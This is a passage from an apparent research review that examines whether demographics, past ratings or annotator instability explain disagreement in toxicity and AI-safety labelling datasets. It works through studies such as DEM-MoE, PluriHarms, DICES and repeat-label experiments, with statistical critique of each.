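Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics improve a model's predictions when it already has individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity labels, from 5,002 annotators. Their basic model processed each comment with RoBERTa and had a separate final layer for each annotator to predict that person's label. They then added a layer for each demographic group, so all women, for example, shared one. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups, because extra layers might improve a model even if the groups were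 meaningless.

The scores below are macro F1, which gives "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels equal weight and would be 100 for perfect predictions.

| Annotators | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

No difference between the models was statistically significant, whether the groups were based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Real groups improved predictions for the youngest annotators by about a point, but shuffled groups improved them just as much.

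Each test used comments that the annotators' layers had not been trained on, but the same annotators had labeled other comments in the training data, about 17 each on average. That is enough to learn most of a person's strictness if the calculation above roughly applies. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether some groups are stricter than others.

The group-layer result is more informative about item-annotator interactions. A model can learn little from seventeen labels about how one woman reacts to sexual insults, but a layer trained on labels from 2,450 women could learn a reaction that many of them share. The group layers did not help, which is evidence against large interactions of this kind for the four traits tested. Orlikowski and colleagues would expect more benefit on comments about the groups being modelled. They tested one trait at a time and left out politics and religion,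 although Kumar and colleagues had recorded both.

A newer, stronger model than RoBERTa might detect subtler patterns. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained large language models on the same kind of task. Adding gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions, but training on individuals' own annotations improved them by a "relatively large margin". RoBERTa's limitations are therefore less likely to explain the earlier result, though this study also omitted politics and religion.

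Researchers can also prompt a language model with a description of an annotator, called a persona, and have it answer as that person would. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) compares predictions of individual annotations with and without a persona. Performance with a persona varied greatly between models. A failed prediction may therefore come from the model representing a group inaccurately, so it is weak evidence about how the group's members differ.

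### A model that selects experts by demographics

Wan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about demographics, but they predicted how many annotators would dissent, not how a particular person would answer. Repeated items may also explain their best result.

A stronger case for using demographics comes from DEM-MoE, the model introduced in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. It combines a representation of the text with embeddings of the annotator and the annotator's demographics. A small network uses this combination to select two or three subnetworks ("experts") that can specialize in different labelling patterns. The model then merges their outputs into a predicted rating.

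DEM-MoE's developers compared it with other models on five datasets and reported the error separately for breakdowns such as age and race. DEM-MoE had the lowest error in every breakdown on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, and in all but race on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. It also did well on ratings of doctors' communication with patients. But on DICES, a Llama model trained with demographic descriptions did better.

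These gains cannot be credited to demographics alone, because DEM-MoE also uses annotator embeddings. The competing models differ from it in both architecture and the information they receive. Shuffling the demographics while keeping the architecture, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, would show how much the demographics contribute.

The toxicity result comes closest to the strict test, because only 40% of the annotators overlapped between the training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% in the other datasets. DEM-MoE gives every new annotator the same default embedding, so its predictions for two new annotators of the same comment can differ only if their demographics differ. But when familiar and new annotators were compared separately, DEM-MoE performed about as well as competing models on the toxicity data. That comparison used ratings averaged by comment, which cancels many of the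 individual differences that demographics might predict, so it neither confirms nor rules out a benefit for new annotators.

The developers attribute the weaker DICES result to a weak demographic signal. They measured this signal with ridge regression, which predicts ratings from traits while shrinking the estimated effects. In the toxicity data, the largest of the six traits' coefficients was 2.06, for age, and the smallest was 0.48, for politics. In DICES, the largest was 0.56, for race. Overall agreement was similar in the two datasets (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 and 0.24), so it does not indicate how much demographics matter.

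The contrast between the datasets is probably exaggerated. Toxicity ratings ran from 1 to 5 and DICES labels from 1 to 3, so the same relative difference gives a coefficient twice as large in the toxicity data. A two-point effect would also be very large for any age group with many members, and may come from a category with few. The same method gives age a coefficient of 1.35 for POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, but Maurer and colleagues found no reliable age effect in those ratings after giving each annotator a baseline.

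The doctor-patient ratings give clearer evidence of individual habits. One competing method used only the identities of the annotators and items, yet it predicted ratings better than the trained Llama model, which had the text and demographics. Since the test conversations were new, the method could only draw on how each annotator had rated other conversations. But rating a doctor's warmth is not a safety judgment, and patients' experiences may make these ratings unusually personal.

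### What past ratings add in PluriHarms

Li and colleagues tested past labels on PluriHarms, where all 100 annotators had rated the same 150 prompts. They used 100 of the prompts as examples, and GPT-4.1 predicted the ratings for the other 50. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.263 |
| A description of values inferred from average ratings | 0.260 |
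| 100 prompts with their average ratings | 0.254 |
| A description of values inferred from the annotator's own ratings | 0.233 |
| 100 prompts with the annotator's own ratings | 0.196 |

With the annotator's own ratings, predictions were off by about 20 points on the original 100-point scale. The error fell from 0.263 to 0.196, but the two figures may seem to use different targets, since Li and colleagues label the first "aggregated" and the second "individual". If the first measured error against average ratings and the second against one person's ratings, the difference would not show how much personal examples help.

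However, they describe calculating errors for each annotator and then averaging them. The labels therefore seem to refer to the examples, with individual ratings as the target throughout. The size of the errors supports this reading, because a model that had seen 100 average ratings should not miss other averages by 25 points. In the fairest comparison, where the model received 100 rated prompts in both cases, replacing average ratings with personal ones reduced the error from 0.254 to 0.196, or by 23%.

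Some of this gain may come from how annotators use the scale rather than from their moral views. If Ana rates everything 20 points higher than average, the model can use her past ratings to raise all its predictions for her. If Ben uses only the ends of the scale, the model can avoid the middle. If both methods' errors are distributed similarly, a 23% lower absolute error means a squared error about 40% lower. Strictness accounts for about 42% of the disagreement within a conversation in DICES, so a similar share in PluriHarms could produce most of the gain. Adjusting the average-based predictions to each annotator's mean and spread would show how much of the gain comes from anything else.

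The descriptions of values fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 produced them by listing the general values and beliefs that an annotator's 100 ratings suggested. Such a list may mention concern for children but is unlikely to mention that Ana adds 20 points to every rating. Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the raw ratings worked better because the descriptions miss some of the factors behind people's judgments.

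Strictness does not explain everything, though. With only 10 or 20 personal examples, predictions were better when Li and colleagues chose prompts similar to the one being tested than when they chose at random. If annotators differed only in strictness, random examples should have worked about as well. Choosing similar prompts gave no consistent benefit with average ratings, so the improvement did not come simply from giving the model more information about the subject. Ana's answers about guns apparently help predict her answers to other questions about guns, beyond what her general strictness predicts. This is evidence of stable item-annotator interactions.

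Li and colleagues did not test a model that received demographics without past ratings, so their experiment shows that past ratings help, but not whether they help more than knowing an annotator's politics or religion. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1 with personal examples, scoring 0.195. Some of the remaining error may come from answers that no model could predict, such as careless ones.

### Groups and rules found in the labels

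Past labels could also reveal groups that researchers had not defined in advance. An algorithm can put annotators who tend to agree in the same cluster. In the earlier table A, it would put Ana and Ben together and Carl and Dee together, since each pair agrees on all six items. In table B, every pair of annotators agrees on exactly two items, so there are no clusters to find.

The clusters in table A may only separate strict annotators from lenient ones. To find shared views about particular subjects, an analyst must first subtract each annotator's average from their labels. The analyst can then check whether the clusters match annotators' politics or religion, if the dataset recorded those. Lourie and colleagues looked for hidden scales in moral dilemmas and found little structure to compare.

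DEM-MoE's experts seem to correspond to social groups, partly because the network that selects experts receives the annotators' demographics, including their politics. In the toxicity data, for example, one expert specialized in Black annotators, people with master's degrees and conservatives. Given that input, the match is not evidence that labels alone would reveal the same groups.

Oesterling and colleagues reconstructed the rules that individual annotators seem to follow in DICES. A language model marked which concepts were present in each conversation, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". An algorithm then looked for combinations of concepts that matched an annotator's "unsafe" labels. For example, one rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. If none of an annotator's rules applies, the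 prediction is "safe".

To check the method, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to label texts while treating either weapons or drugs as safe, and the reconstructed rules reflected the difference. Across five language models acting as annotators, the rules predicted between 71% and 83% of labels on new texts. The method can therefore recover artificial policies, but human annotators may be less consistent.

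The rules revealed three ways in which the human annotators' labels differed from the experts'. Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some also treated follow-up questions about harmful topics as unsafe, since they could encourage the user to continue.

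An annotator who misunderstands the task and consistently judges the user instead of the reply can be as predictable from past labels as one with unusual values. Oesterling and colleagues also used all 123 original annotators, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work, so some reconstructed policies may reflect careless habits.

Oesterling and colleagues then compared groups by fitting rules to each group's majority label. The rules for millennials, but not for older annotators, included one against kindly changing the subject after a false claim. It applied to a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot eventually asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest.

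To test whether such rules captured real group differences, the researchers took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and calculated how often a rule unique to the first group applied while no shared rule did. A high score is partly automatic. If both sets of rules reproduced their groups' labels perfectly, the score would be 100% even for randomly formed groups, because a shared rule would predict "unsafe" for both groups and so could not apply to these conversations. Comparing the real groups with random ones, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did for the Group Association Index, would be a better test.

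This analysis grouped annotators by gender, age, education and ethnicity. It had no data on politics or religion, so it cannot test whether people with similar reconstructed policies share political or religious beliefs. PluriHarms would allow that comparison because its annotators reported both, although 150 ratings per person may be too few to reconstruct detailed policies.

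## Asking the same annotator again

PluriHarms and the harmful-language datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed have no repeat labels, in which the same annotator judges the same item again. An annotator who calls a conversation unsafe today but would call it safe next week adds to the disagreement in a dataset without expressing their group's view or a lasting view of their own. DICES removed low-quality annotators, but that doesn't show how often the remaining ones would change their answers.

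### What repeat labels measure

Suppose each annotator has a fixed probability p of calling a particular item "unsafe". Someone with a firm view has a p near 0 or 1, while someone who is torn or guessing has a p near 0.5. Let m be the average of p across annotators and V its variance. Two different annotators disagree when one says "unsafe" and the other "safe":

disagreement between people = 2m(1 − m)

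An annotator who labels the item twice gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Since the average of p² is m² + V, the average rate of change across annotators is:

disagreement of people with themselves = 2m(1 − m) − 2V

Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves twice the variance of individual tendencies:

disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves = 2V

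If every annotator chooses labels by tossing a coin, V is zero and annotators disagree with their own earlier answers as often as with one another. If half the annotators always say "unsafe" and the other half never do, V reaches its maximum of 0.25 and nobody changes their answer when asked again.

In a hypothetical dataset, two annotators labeling the same item disagree 40% of the time, and one annotator labeling it twice gives a different label 15% of the time. The remaining 25 percentage points come from stable differences between people, which account for 62.5% of the disagreement. Group membership, strictness and lasting personal reactions together can explain at most that share. If politics explains 5% of all the disagreement, it explains 8% of the part that comes from stable differences.

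The derivation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once p is fixed, which is false if people remember their first answer and repeat it. If a third of the annotators do this, the observed rate of change falls from 15% to 10%, and stable differences appear to account for 30 points instead of 25. A longer interval between the two answers makes people less likely to remember the first, but it also gives them more time to change their minds, and the calculation counts a considered change of mind as instability.

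Repeat labels also cannot detect a consistent misreading of unclear instructions, which counts as a stable difference.

### Repeat labels for offensive language and hate speech

Few dataset builders collect repeat labels. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen did not give enough information to determine the interval between labels, and most of the others repeated items within the same session, when memory is strongest. Two of the papers compared different intervals, and both found that annotators were less consistent after longer ones.

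Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which is the source of the 25% inconsistency rate that Xu and Jurgens cite. Sixteen US annotators labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and relabelled them two weeks later. The offensive language items were tweets from the collection that Sandri and colleagues had sorted by cause of disagreement. Annotators disagreed with each other on 31.7% of labels and changed 25.6% of their own. The difference is 6.1 points, so stable differences between people account for about 19% of the disagreement.

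That share is imprecise because the 6.1 points have a margin of error of about 6 points, judging by the variation between items. Abercrombie and colleagues also chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so their sample may over-represent tweets that individual annotators are undecided about. The share is probably higher in some other datasets, such as DICES, where differences in annotators' general strictness alone account for about 42% of the disagreement.

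Across all four tasks, even the most consistent annotator changed 18.5% of their labels, so a few careless people do not explain the changes. The least consistent annotator changed 32.5%, but with 200 items per person, chance alone would produce much of that difference.

The rate for hate speech was almost identical. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found that annotators gave the same label 74.5% of the time when asked again after a similar interval. *Consistency is Key* reports this figure but not the matching rate of disagreement between annotators, so it does not show how much of the hate-speech disagreement was stable. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that checking self-consistency is particularly valuable for subjective tasks,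 where low agreement between annotators need not mean poor work.

### Moral dilemmas a week later

Psychologists have collected repeat judgments that are closer to those in the moral datasets. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all from the UK, whether someone should cause one death to save five others. They rated six such dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the dilemmas harder to recognize.

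On average, 49% of ratings changed and 14% moved to the opposite side of the midpoint. The correlation between the first and second ratings of a dilemma averaged 0.66. If the spread of ratings is similar on both occasions, this correlation is the share of within-item variance that is stable over time, so about two-thirds of the disagreement reflected lasting differences between people. Lauderdale and colleagues' survey of policy questions gave a lower share, about 55%.

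Participants might have reconsidered the dilemmas during the week. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited them back for a third round, and 241 gave usable answers. A person who changes their mind for a reason should usually keep the new view, but people who changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Participants who said reflection or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only about 17% of the changes between the first two rounds. So most of the instability does not look like moral learning, although people may not remember why they changed an answer.

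Scores for annotators' values are also unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies in which people completed the moral foundations questionnaire twice. The correlation for care, which the questionnaire's creators call "harm", was 0.71 in one and 0.51 in the other. A score with a retest correlation of 0.71 explains only about 71% of the variance that a perfectly measured score would. Care was the only general trait whose effect held in both halves of D3CODE, and its real effect may be larger than the estimate.

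### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated choices more often. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients' features and swapped the patients' positions on the screen so that participants would not recognize the repeats.

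In an earlier experiment, *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants for similar choices in ten sessions over two weeks. They found that models trained on a person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions, but each study had fewer than 50 participants. In their later study, Keswani and colleagues analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

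On average, participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. These percentages are lower than the rates of change in the derivation. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about a third of the time. The sample may also be unusually reliable, because Keswani and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, and most of those who passed did not complete three sessions.

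Instability limits how well an annotator's past labels can predict new ones. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants who were least stable, both in their repeated answers and in the models fitted to each session, than for the most stable group. Instability may also explain some of the error that remained when GPT-4.1 predicted PluriHarms ratings from an annotator's own examples.

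### Inconsistency without real repeats

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels used to train AI systems do not express a preference. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators in PRISM and PluriHarms, neither of which includes planned repeat questions.

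Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one annotator had scored replies to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The replies were identical in only 65 pairs, and in 44 of these they also came from the same model. These 44 are real, if accidental, repeats. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. However, the surrounding conversations may have differed, and all 44 pairs were selected because their scores differed, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how often annotators are inconsistent.

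For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). But the researchers judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harmfulness. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps. In their more detailed analysis, the researchers treat a clearly higher rating for the second prompt as consistent, but they include it as an inconsistency in the 36%. About 106 of the 240 cases are of this kind.

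The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. In about 17% of these comparisons, the annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Even these two prompts averaged 80 and 65 across annotators, so the wording may have conveyed a real difference in danger.

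### Removing "inconsistent" annotators

To measure the effect on majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different score, which they calculated for each annotator on each theme, such as child harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the annotator's ratings

This ratio does not measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose Ana rates five prompts about guns 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, from a legal purchase to smuggling, and spreads her ratings just as widely on other themes. Her ratio is about 1 even if she would give the same ratings next week, and Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such a ratio as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Ben rates every gun prompt 90 without reading past the word "gun", while his ratings on other themes vary. His ratio for guns is 0, the most consistent score possible.

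Li and colleagues varied the severity of the prompts in PluriHarms, so a careful annotator should give very different ratings within a theme. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variance in the ratio, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators on 150 prompts. The majority harm label changed on 17 prompts when they used only the half of annotators with lower ratios, and on 11 when they used only the half with higher ratios. Removing the high-ratio half therefore changes about 11% of labels, which suggests a smaller effect than the paper's best-known result, that filtering out these annotators reverses the label on 18.6% of prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

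Even the 11% may reflect leniency rather than inconsistency. Annotators with high ratios gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, so the filter mainly removes lenient people. Removing them would turn some "not harmful" majorities into "harmful" ones even if every annotator were consistent.

None of the 14 annotator traits and psychological factors, including politics and the importance of religion, significantly predicted the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that builders cannot screen out inconsistent people by their traits. Given what the ratio measures, this result does not show whether some groups change their answers more often than others.

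A perspectivist could object that researchers who decide in advance how prompts should compare may mistake an unusual but sincere annotator for an inconsistent one. In one prompt, the user asks which household items people use for self-injury and says they want to avoid the risks. In another, the user asks a similar question without giving a reason. Ghafouri and colleagues expected the first to seem less harmful, but 11 of 98 annotators rated it clearly more harmful. Some may have thought the user was at risk. The researchers attribute such ratings to annotators having no real preferences, though they concede that "idiosyncratic value systems" could also explain them.

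The objection is strong against the PluriHarms results, because both methods compare ratings of different prompts, but it is much weaker against exact repeats. Even if Ana's values are very unusual, they give her no reason to rate the same prompt 100 one week and 0 the next, unless she has changed her mind or is torn.

### Are contested items less stable?

Keswani and colleagues found that participants changed their answers more often when the choice between patients involved more trade-offs. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. The researchers also used each person's other choices to estimate how close a decision was for them, and people changed their answers more often when the decision was closer. People who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent too, which is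 the opposite of what we would expect if rushing caused the changes.

These results connect the item explanation with the noise explanation. An evenly balanced item can leave each annotator nearly undecided, and a passing thought or a slightly different reading then changes the answer. Annotators will disagree on such an item even if they share the same values.

Contested items must be less stable to some extent for mathematical reasons. V cannot be negative, so people cannot, on average, disagree with themselves more often than with others. If only 5% of annotator pairs disagree on an item, annotators can change their answers to it at most 5% of the time. A more informative test is whether instability makes up a larger share of the disagreement on contested items than on other items.

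Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas do not show this pattern. "Transplant" had the fewest reversals, 8% compared with 12% for "Baby", but its correlation between rounds was lower, at 0.61 compared with 0.74. The size and frequency of the changes imply that ratings varied more between people on "Baby", with a variance of about 4.5 compared with 2.7 on "Transplant". The share of the variation that was stable was therefore larger for the more contested dilemma, although six dilemmas are too few to establish a rule.

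Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use repeat labels to find out why annotators disagreed on each item. They proposed that an item is subjective if annotators disagree with one another but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they also disagree with themselves. Two researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications did not match the measured agreement. The two also agreed poorly with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 for offensive language. Sixteen repeat labels per item are probably too few to tell why an item is contested, since the standard error on the rate at which its labels change is about 11 percentage points.
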